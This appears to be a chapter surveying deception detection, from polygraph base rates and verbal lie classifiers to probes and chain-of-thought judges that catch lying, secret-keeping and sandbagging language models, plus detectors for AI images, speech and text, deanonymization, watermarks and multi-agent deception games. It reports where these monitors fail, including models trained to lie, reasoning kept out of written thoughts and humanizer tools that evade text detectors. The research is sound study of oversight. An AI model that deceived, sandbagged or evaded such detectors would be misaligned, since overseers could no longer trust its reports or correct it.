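In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that people miss lies mainly because liars and honest people behave too similarly, rather than because people look for the wrong signs, such as avoiding eye contact. They compared the behaviour that makes people seem dishonest with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying, and found that the two matched quite well. Judges said they relied on eye contact, but it had little effect on their decisions. In terms of the statistical limit described earlier, the total variation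 distance between liars' and honest people's behaviour is small.

Lies are probably hard to detect partly because people get practice at lying. Most people tell minor lies often and feel little guilt about them, so they don't show the torment that others expect of a liar. In experiments, judges who saw only a speaker's face did no better than chance, and lies were slightly harder to detect when the liar had time to prepare. Experiments may understate how well people lie, because they require everyone to lie, including people who would normally avoid it.

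In these experiments, speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, and judges disbelieved nearly 40% of true statements. This is a problem for a government making a true threat, such as Russia's warning in July 1914.

If weak signs are the main obstacle to detecting lies, interviewers should try to strengthen them, for example by making lying more mentally demanding. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which this approach raised accuracy from 56% to 71%. A judge can also use evidence from outside the conversation. Bond and DePaulo note that outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or other people. The CIA similarly caught Ames through his bank deposits.

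### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed it twice while spying for the Soviet Union. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, used a hypothetical example to show why even a fairly accurate test is bad at finding spies among a large staff.

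Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90. The council considered 0.90 better than anyone should expect from a polygraph. The examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
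| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

The difficulty comes from the base rate, which is the share of people tested who are guilty. If half of them were spies, 83% of those who failed on the sensitive setting would be spies. The same test could therefore help choose between two theft suspects but be almost useless for screening the staff of a government laboratory.

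Doctors often deal with this problem by giving everyone who fails a cheap test a more accurate one. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. A second test with the same accuracy would not be enough. Even if its errors were independent of the first test's, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. In practice the errors would probably overlap, since someone anxious during one test is likely to be anxious during the next.

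The National Research Council found that polygraph tests detected lies clearly better than chance across 52 sets of laboratory data. But the people tested had no training in beating the polygraph, and most had lied about a mock crime with little at stake. The council warned that trained spies might beat the test more often, though it had little evidence on how much more often.

It also thought that the polygraph could deter spies or prompt confessions if people believed it worked. That benefit depends on people overestimating the test's accuracy, so it would be much smaller with an advanced AI system that could estimate the accuracy for itself.

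### Computers that look for lies in people's words

Computers detect lies better than untrained judges do. Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 computer models that classified written or transcribed statements as true or false. The models' average accuracy was 74.4% when truths and lies were equally common, compared with 54% for people. The comparison is only rough, because the models and the people judged different statements. About two fifths of the reports they covered dealt with fake product reviews, which have little in common with a diplomat's promises.

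An accuracy of 74% would exceed the two-thirds threshold in the opening bargaining example, but 54% would not. Neither would be enough if only one opponent in five were strong.

More capable language software has not raised accuracy at detecting lies much. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues found that large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods. People who score statements with a detailed checklist reach about 70%. Because such different methods get similar results, Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

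Part of that ceiling may come from mislabelled statements. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. In many experiments, researchers told participants to lie and assumed that everything they then said was a lie. If one label in ten is wrong, and the detector's errors are independent of the labelling errors, a detector that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 74% of the time.

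Detectors also look better than they are when they are trained and tested on parts of the same dataset. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, and accuracy there was about 5 percentage points lower than in single-dataset tests. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) similarly reports that classifiers generally separated lies from truths more clearly in the dataset they had trained on, although one dataset was an exception.

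The setting mattered more. Loconte and colleagues estimate about 80% accuracy for statements from online experiments but only 62% for statements from offline ones, such as face-to-face interviews in a laboratory. The offline estimate is very uncertain, and those studies usually had less training data. Still, a negotiation is more like a face-to-face interview than an online form, so 74% is probably too optimistic for talks between rivals.

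Better tests of lie detection should soon be possible. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, put 41 datasets with 387,995 statements into a common format so that researchers can train a detector on some and test it on others. They wrote to 82 authors whose data they could not find online, but only three provided it, so they had to leave out many more datasets. More than 95% of the statements are in English, so the archive will be less useful for testing how well detectors work across languages.

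### Why an AI system may be easier to read

The owner of an AI system can observe far more than an interviewer can. When a language model writes a reply, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The owner can record these and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish lies from honest answers. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the owner can read it.

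A polygraph measures bodily changes that lying sometimes causes, but fear and anxiety cause them too. An AI system's activations contain the computation that produced the lie, though researchers may not be able to find it. The system's owner can also rerun a conversation thousands of times and change one detail each time, whereas nobody can return a human suspect to the same moment and ask the question differently.

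It is difficult to find out whether a lie detector works. An experimenter can ask a human volunteer to describe a picture falsely and be fairly sure that the volunteer knows the truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples of AI deception that they can label with similar confidence.

Smith and colleagues are most concerned about strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks, whereas a stick insect deceives birds without trying to. It can be hard to tell which of these cases an AI system's false statement is closer to. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without representing what Alice believes.

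Instructions can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. If researchers tell a model to play a dishonest character, it may treat the exercise as fiction and not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can change what a model appears to believe, so that a false answer is sincere. A detector that did not flag that answer would be right, but the researchers would record an error.

More careful experiments can reduce these doubts. Researchers can vary what the model is told about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes. This helps test whether the model understands the listener or has just learned that a behaviour works. But Smith and colleagues think none of the available solutions is enough alone.

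### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to deal with this problem by checking what their models believed. The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors:

- A judge, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, read the chain of thought and the answer and rated how likely the model was to be lying.
- The Apollo probe looked for signs of lying in the model's activations as it wrote its answer.
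- The Did-You-Lie probe asked the model whether it had just lied and examined the activations behind its yes or no.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asked 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and used the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

In the first experiment, 31 models were prompted either to lie or to be honest about trivia questions they could answer correctly. The models had from 2 billion to a trillion parameters (weights), all published by their developers. Every detector tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between model capability and detector accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means accuracy always rises with capability.

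This result is surprising because more capable models might be expected to hide their lies better. Cooney and colleagues suggest that more capable models may represent their own honesty in a way that is easier to read. Such models may also lie more consistently when instructed to, which would make the test examples cleaner. However, the models were not trying to hide signs of lying in their activations or reasoning.

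In the second experiment, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One kind believed the user was a woman. It chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender when the user asked directly. They kept only conversations in which the chain of thought showed the model held the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected some models' behaviour on new tasks.

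The table shows the median results for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. Balanced accuracy counts lies and honest answers equally.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
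| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Two of the three fell to little better than guessing. AUROC fell less, so part of the problem was the threshold the researchers had set for calling an answer a lie. Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold based on ordinary replies no longer separated the two well. An investigator could choose a better threshold with examples of the model's lies, but would rarely have any before catching the model lying.

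The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier still performed poorly when Cooney and colleagues only told a model to keep the user's gender secret, so training was not the only cause. Both seem to have trouble with that kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe stayed at 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later fall.

The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had already removed conversations in which the reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief. A model that could keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch.

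Checking beliefs this way is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model secretly believes something, researchers must first detect the belief, so their tests can include only lies that some method can detect. The history of espionage has the same bias toward deceptions that were detected.

Base rates matter here too. The Apollo probe's designers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. If 10 of 10,000 replies were lies, the corrected probe would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 honest replies. That is far better than the polygraph in the council's example, but most of the replies it flagged would still be honest.

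### Withheld capability

A rival may want to know whether an AI system is hiding an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging resembles Japan's concealment of its army's strength before 1904, except that a developer can test an AI system as often as it likes.

One type of model in Cooney and colleagues' second experiment deliberately underperformed on some mathematics questions. The detectors judged whether the model was lying when it answered questions about this underperformance, not whether a low score was deliberate. The medians in the table combine this type with six others, so they are only a rough guide to how well detectors find hidden ability. The medians suggest that methods that work well on ordinary prompted lies may do little better than chance on a model trained to hide what it can do.

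A low score is hard to interpret because a system that can't do a task and one that won't may give the same wrong answer. If better questions or more computing time reveal the ability, the tester knows the system has it, but failing to reveal it tells the tester much less. It should therefore usually be easier to confirm that a rival has a capability than to confirm that it lacks one, and some of the bargains discussed earlier depend on confirming that a capability is absent.

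### Using a lie detector during training

A developer can also use a detector to make a model more honest. In preference learning, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If these evaluators miss a convincing lie, they may reward it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses a probe to send suspicious replies to a more careful evaluator.

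Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated the evaluators. When the probe missed a lie, the cheap evaluator preferred it to the truth 73% of the time, and when the probe flagged one, the careful evaluator did so only 12% of the time. After training, they measured what share of the model's replies were lies that the probe didn't flag.

With the probe set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, that share fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. It fell both because detection improved and because the larger models were already less deceptive before the last stage of training. Their lower initial deception partly offset their greater skill at learning what the cheap evaluator rated highly.

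The remaining 14% is still about one reply in seven. The probe had separated lies from truths almost perfectly on the prepared examples, with an AUROC above 0.98. It did less well on the trained models' own replies, probably in part because those replies differed from the examples.

The probe also flagged many more truthful replies as lies when its training data differed from the task. In one group of models, a probe trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. In another test, the probe was trained on replies written by people or other models, then tested on replies written by the model being probed. At its most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies from a model with 8 billion parameters.

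Neither experiment directly trained a model to evade the lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the probe only to decide who would evaluate each reply, because earlier researchers had found that models can learn to evade a detector when training rewards them for lowering its score. Cooney and colleagues also left out this kind of training and consider it an important next step. The finding that lies are easier to detect in larger models therefore applies to models whose training put little pressure on them to evade detection.

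### Why a rival's system may stay closed

The owner of an AI system has most of the advantages in reading it. Both probes need the system's activations, the Unrelated Questions classifier needs its word probabilities, and the judge worked from its chain of thought. A rival in a negotiation would probably provide none of these, so the finder would have only the system's messages and actions, much as with a human negotiator.

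An AI system's messages might reveal even less than a person's. A company or government using it can check a reply before sending it, delay every answer by the same amount, and have another model remove revealing phrases. It can also run its own lie detectors on the system and use the results to choose which messages to send, so better detectors could help it hide lies as much as they help others find them.

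A party that trained a lie-detection probe on its own AI system could not simply apply it to a rival's. Different models encode information differently in their activations, and Cooney and colleagues trained their three trainable detectors separately for each model they examined. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that even within one model, a change in the data could sharply raise the number of false accusations.

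A rival might build its negotiator from a published model, which the finder could study in detail, but the rival could train its copy further before using it. A finder with only the original would have less to work with than Cooney and colleagues, who trained new detectors on each of their deceptive models and found that most of the detectors still did badly.

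## Tests of detectors against synthetic media, AI-written text and disguised authors

A finder that cannot look inside a rival's AI system can still study what the system produces. Researchers have built detectors that try to tell whether a person or a machine made an image, a recording or a text. New generators appear every few months, so researchers can track how well a detector works as generators improve.

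### How a detector learns

To train a detector, researchers show a neural network many items labelled "real" or "generated", and a program adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. The detector then scores each new item, and its user chooses the threshold above which to call an item generated.

A detector can learn to rely on differences between real and generated examples that have nothing to do with how they were made. If most of the real images were landscapes and most of the generated ones portraits, it might only learn to recognise faces. To prevent this, in *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired real and generated images with similar subjects and saved them all in the same file format. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took passages from scientific papers that predate ChatGPT and had language models write replacements using the rest of each paper.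 They then used about 350,000 other human passages to find the threshold at which their detector would wrongly flag one in 1,000 human passages.

Even a carefully prepared detector tends to learn patterns specific to the generators in its training data. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes detectors' poor results on new image generators to training data that cover only a small part of what generators can produce. Speech detectors have the same weakness. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes one that relied on narrow cues in the sound spectrum and failed on newer synthesisers, which leave different traces.

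### Training a generator against a detector

Geist and Blumenthal thought militaries could forge sensor signatures with a generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The network's generator turns random numbers into images, and its detector, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum of two averages, log D over real images and log(1 − D) over generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower that sum.

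For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities that the real source and the generator produce it. An image that is twice as likely to come from the real source scores two thirds. The generator improves by producing more such images, until the two probabilities are equal everywhere and every score is one half. The total variation distance is then zero, and no detector can do better than guess.

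Real training stops well short of that point. The generator learns to fool only the discriminator it trained with, so a different detector may still catch its output. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several speech synthesisers trained against a discriminator, though many newer generators use other methods.

The finder can use the same technique. *Where Detectors Fail* uses a detector's scores to steer an image generator towards realistic images that the detector misses, then trains the detector on them. As in the scambaiting simulation, whichever side adjusts last has the advantage.

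### Images

Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Most were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. One detector, AIDE, caught only 0.1% of the generated images. After training on 12,660 of the new images, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 14% of real ones. The new images still contained detectable traces that AIDE's earlier training had not prepared it to detect.

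The team's own detector did best, with 88.5% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 10%. On two other image collections, its accuracy fell to 70% and 68%, and its false-positive rate rose to 26% and 47%.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested unchanged detectors on images posted on X over three years. About 10,900 were AI-generated images that users had reported as misleading, and an equal number were real. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of generated images detected fell from 75% to 39% for RINE and from 71% to 42% for B-Free, both specialised detectors. The share fell less for Gemma 3, a general-purpose AI model, from 82% to 62%, but Gemma 3 had also helped to label the images, which may have raised its score. False-positive rates stayed roughly level, with averages between 15% and 31% for the six systems tested.

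The true decline could be steeper, because the sample contains only fakes that somebody noticed, but regular retraining might have prevented much of it. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested retrained versions of the same two detectors on 33 generators. B-Free's average AUROC works out at 0.94 for the 19 older generators and 0.89 for the 14 released after December 2024, while RINE's falls from 0.87 to 0.84. Both falls are smaller than those on X, though unsuitable thresholds may explain part of the difference, as with the lie-detecting probes.

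A deceiver can also use a real picture, which even a perfect detector of synthetic images would pass. In the collection that Chrysidis and colleagues assembled, 60% of the misleading image posts and 76% of the misleading video posts showed authentic material with a false description.

### Speech and video

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with much newer speech generators. Listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real.

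| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| People's accuracy on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Machine detector's overall accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

People caught nearly as many fakes as before but mistook 36% of real recordings for fakes, up from 27%. Müller and Choong think listeners have become more suspicious of all speech. Different recordings may explain some of the change, because at least two of the three sources of real speech used in 2026 did not exist in 2021.

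Performance varied by generator. People caught only 61% of the fakes from commercial services. The machine detector did worst on speech from systems built like language models, with 84% accuracy. The detector was built in-house and trained partly on private data, so its results may not be typical.

Detectors often do much worse under conditions they weren't trained on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard test had an equal error rate above 50% on other recordings. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, so 50% is no better than guessing. Mao and colleagues tested eight detectors against 17 generators, and no detector worked well against every generator. They also note that compressing or re-recording fake speech makes it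 noticeably harder to detect.

Recognising a familiar voice offers little protection against voice cloning. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted a cloned voice as the real speaker's about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Detectors do no better on video. In *RobustSora* (2025), the best of ten detectors was 82% accurate. When the researchers erased the watermarks that some generators add, the share of AI videos the detectors caught fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, so they had partly been relying on the watermarks. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56 for two general video classifiers on commercial and other closed generators.

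A hider who builds a fake video from real frames is even harder to catch. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested AI models given extra training in detecting generated videos. On average, they caught 71% of videos generated from text alone, 43% of those that started from a real frame and 28% of those with a real frame at each end. Human reviewers caught 60% of the generated videos and mistook 23% of the real ones for generated.

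### AI-written text

The best evidence on what happens when both sides improve comes from *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 language models from three generations each write 1,000 short texts, then asked every model whether a person or a machine had written each text. The table gives average accuracy, with human and machine texts equally common.

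| Writer | Detector from 2023–early 2024 | Detector from 2024–25 | Detector from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 52% | 62% | 95% |
| 2024–25 | 52% | 62% | 95% |
| 2026 | 53% | 58% | 92% |

When writer and detector come from the same generation, detection accuracy rises from 52% in the oldest generation to 62% in the middle one and 92% in the newest. The newest writers are somewhat harder to catch, since the newest detectors missed 13% of their texts but only 6% of the middle generation's. But detectors improved far more than writers. The newest detectors wrongly flagged 4% of human texts, compared with 37% for middle-generation detectors.

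This is a clear win for modelling, although the writers were not trying to hide. The human texts also came from a public collection, which the newest models may have been trained on. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own writing than that of other models from the same generation.

*LLMTrace* (2025) likewise did not find newer generators harder to detect, and one of its detectors did significantly better on them. The paper warns that this is probably because the detector's training data contained few texts like those of the oldest models.

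Detection can work even on technical writing. Huang and colleagues trained a detector that reads images of scientific pages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 92% of mathematical proofs and 93% of ordinary passages written by five leading AI models. It also caught most of the proofs that another AI model had judged correct, so it was probably responding to style rather than to mistakes. A model could therefore become much better at mathematics without becoming harder to detect.

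People with practice can also be good at detecting AI-written text. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues reported that a majority vote of five people who often used ChatGPT for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles.

AI-written text is much harder to detect after somebody edits it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, though given the sample size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the versions that an AI model had written or rewritten, and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. Both missed at least 96% of those versions after a commercial "humanizer", a tool for evading detectors, reworded them. The study did not check whether the humanizer preserved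 the meaning, so its users may end up with worse papers.

Editing can also cause detectors to flag honest writers' work. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after an AI model had only improved their prose. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors that wrongly flagged 1% of human documents before paraphrasing flagged up to 20% afterwards. Another edit, which readers would not notice, made one simple detector flag 98% of human documents. A hider could use such edits to discredit a detector by making it flag human text.

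### Identifying anonymous writers

Authorship attribution tries to identify who wrote a text. Its traditional method, stylometry, compares habits that writers seldom think about, such as how often they use common words. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it on twelve disputed essays from *The Federalist Papers*. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, while James Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison had probably written all twelve.

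Suppose Hamilton used "upon" 3 times per 1,000 words, Madison used it 0.2 times, and each use is independent. If the word never appears in a 2,000-word essay, its absence multiplies the odds that Madison was the author by about 270. In a 200-word letter, its absence multiplies them by less than 2. A detector can combine hundreds of such habits, but a short text still provides less evidence than a long one.

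Language models can also use what a writer says to identify them. A writer might mention a town where one person in 5,000 lives, a profession that one in 500 shares and a hobby that one in 100 has. If these are independent, only one person in 250 million fits all three. Investigators could always combine such details by hand, but they seldom had time to do it for thousands of accounts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous material from users of the forum Hacker News and from people Anthropic had interviewed. The agent identified people with high precision, which means that most of the names it gave were right, but not necessarily that it could name most of the writers. The same work would take a human investigator hours.

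Lermen and colleagues ran further tests on accounts they knew belonged to the same person, so they could check the results. They used Hacker News profiles that referred to the person's LinkedIn page, and split one user's Reddit history into two artificial accounts. These writers had probably made little effort to hide, so a more careful writer would be harder to find.

Deliberately changing one's writing style is effective against traditional stylometry. In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt reported that volunteers without special training could reduce the accuracy of several methods to roughly chance by disguising their style or imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Language models now make such rewriting easy. But changing the style of a post about beekeeping in Bristol doesn't remove the topic or the location, and removing every revealing fact may leave little of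 the post's content.

Attribution also seems likely to get easier as AI improves for people with long public records. Even if they change their style, they cannot reliably withdraw old posts that others have already copied. A better model in 2030 could compare posts from 2015 whose author never expected such a search, just as stored encrypted messages can be attacked later with better methods.

### Watermarks and signed provenance

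Honest parties can make their output easier to detect by marking it. One kind of text watermark uses a secret key to pick about half the vocabulary as "favoured" before each word, then makes the model choose favoured words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

Suppose unwatermarked text uses favoured words 50% of the time and watermarked text uses them 60% of the time. In 400 words, the watermarked text's count of favoured words would on average be four standard deviations above the unwatermarked average. Unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 30,000 tries. If someone replaces half of the watermarked words with ordinary text, the excess shrinks to five percentage points, and the detector needs 1,600 words for the same confidence.

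Google DeepMind and Anthropic have announced text watermarks, but Yuan and colleagues found that most of the 15 models they studied had none switched on. Watermarking also cannot detect text from a rival that runs its own model and chooses not to mark the output. Heavy rewriting can remove a watermark, and someone who learns to imitate one could make human writing look machine-made.

Signed provenance helps the owner of a genuine item prove where it came from, rather than helping others detect fakes. A camera or editing program attaches a digital signature to a file, and the signature also reveals any later change. This could help a government that releases a real recording in a crisis, when listeners might otherwise dismiss it as fake.

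A missing signature is stronger evidence that a photograph is fake when more honest photographs are signed. Suppose 1% of photographs are fake and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If 10% of honest photographs are signed, only about 1% of unsigned photographs are fake. That share rises to 9% if 90% of honest photographs are signed, and to 91% if 99.9% are. This resembles the unravelling in the bargaining section, where silence becomes suspicious once everyone with good news discloses it.

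Current practice is far from that point, partly because many websites strip such data from uploaded files. A signature also cannot show that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a screen.

### What gave one side the advantage

Rewriting alone does not reliably hide AI text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small language model raised the AUROC of every detector, apparently because it added more patterns typical of machine writing. A heavier second round cut one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that plain paraphrasing can also make text easier for one well-known detector to flag, whereas paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores evades even robust detectors. Access to a detector for testing therefore matters more than the ability to rewrite. Keeping the detector private would make evasion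 harder, but a commercial service has to answer its customers' queries.

The finder's equivalent of that access is having samples of the generator's output. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors trained on other OpenAI models generally struggled with essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini, while a detector trained on all the models detected each very well. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026), fixed detectors made more errors on a speech generator's updated output, but retraining on that output improved detection again. A detector can still work fairly well on a generator missing from its training data if nobody is trying to evade detection. A smaller version of Huang and colleagues' page-reading detector caught 81% of a model's proofs when that model was left out of training, compared with 88% when it was included.

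The amount of text also matters for detectors, as it does for stylometry and watermarks. Huang and colleagues found the commercial detector Pangram 4 especially weak on short passages.

As with lie detection, these conditions mostly favour the hider in a confidential negotiation, where messages are few and short. A finder with years of a rival's public writing is in a much better position, especially if most of it was written before the rival knew what a detector would look for.

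## Experiments with learning agents that hide, seek and deceive

Most tests of detectors hold one side fixed while the other adapts. Learning agents can adapt to each other over millions of games, so researchers can watch hiding and finding develop together from scratch.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders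 time to prepare. Agents could lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

Nobody rewarded the agents for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to do so because it helped them hide or seek.

| Phase | What the agents learned | Episodes since the previous phase | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | – | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from locked boxes | 25 million | 25 million |
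| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 75 million | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 10 million | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 270 million | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | No figure | No figure |

The totals are approximate, since Baker and colleagues elsewhere give 132 million episodes for reaching phase 4. To surf, a seeker climbed a locked ramp onto a box, gripped the box and pushed itself along. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't on the ground.

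The hiders needed 10 million episodes to counter the ramps, while the seekers needed 75 million to get past the forts and 270 million to get past the locked ramps. For about 345 million of the first 380 million episodes, the seekers could not beat the hiders' latest defence. The hiders probably had less to learn in phase 4, because they already knew how to move and lock objects.

A single neural network played both hider and seeker, so one training pressure can produce skilled hiding and skilled seeking at the same time. Separate networks for the two roles also went through all six phases, but needed more games.

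The sequence seems to have ended because the environment allowed no further strategies. Baker and colleagues thought agents in this world would probably never get beyond the six phases. The hiders made the last discovery, but their reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock every box.

The researchers had expected phase 4 to be the last, with the hiders winning, and they might have been right without the quirk that made surfing possible. In a simpler version with one fixed room, the hiders pulled the ramp inside and blocked the doors, and the seekers found no way to get in. With no walls and fixed starting positions, only two phases appeared.

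In another extension, the seekers scored by collecting food and the hiders by stopping them. While the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner, then walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a fort around the food.

The hide-and-seek experiment provides less evidence about deception than its name suggests. Every agent knew which team the others were on, and a seeker outside a fort mainly had to work out how to get in, not whether another agent was bluffing.

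### Games with hidden roles

Language models have played games in which the players have to work out who is lying. In *Among Us*, impostors pretend to be crewmates and secretly kill the real ones. The crewmates win by finishing a set of tasks or by voting out every impostor.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 text-based games with 18 models and gave each model separate Elo skill ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but performed about the same as smaller and non-reasoning models when playing as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress at the frontier was improving deception more than detection.

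Team size may explain part of this gap. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, each running on a randomly chosen model. If a team's chances depend on its average skill, the same improvement in one player raises an impostor team's average two and a half times as much as a crewmate team's. Crewmate ratings would then differ less than impostor ratings, even if the models varied as much in detection skill as in deception skill.

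Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, avoided this problem by having one model control both impostors and one model control all six crewmates. They tested 12 models in 1,152 matches of a version of *Among Us* built in the video game Minecraft. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71.

But crewmates can win without detecting anyone. In a related set of 192 matches, they won 105, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors. The correlation may therefore mainly reflect that some models are better at the whole game. The three best impostors also worked to look innocent between meetings, pretending to do tasks 12.6 times a game, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst.

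Werewolf is a better test of detection because it has no tasks, so the villagers must identify the werewolves to win. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each model contributed in each role over 31,472 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the two best models overall, did well both as werewolves and as villagers, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. This is the best evidence here that deception and detection improve together. It is less clear that they improve with general capability, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview also led at chess but lost money at poker.

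Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, found no consistent advantage for larger models in a much simpler game. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and a villager has to decide which of them to believe. From 14,000 games between ten models, Costa and Vicente estimated each model's skill at deception (m), disclosure (d) and detection (v). In their formula, the mafioso's chance of winning, p, satisfies

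log(p / (1 − p)) = v(m − d)

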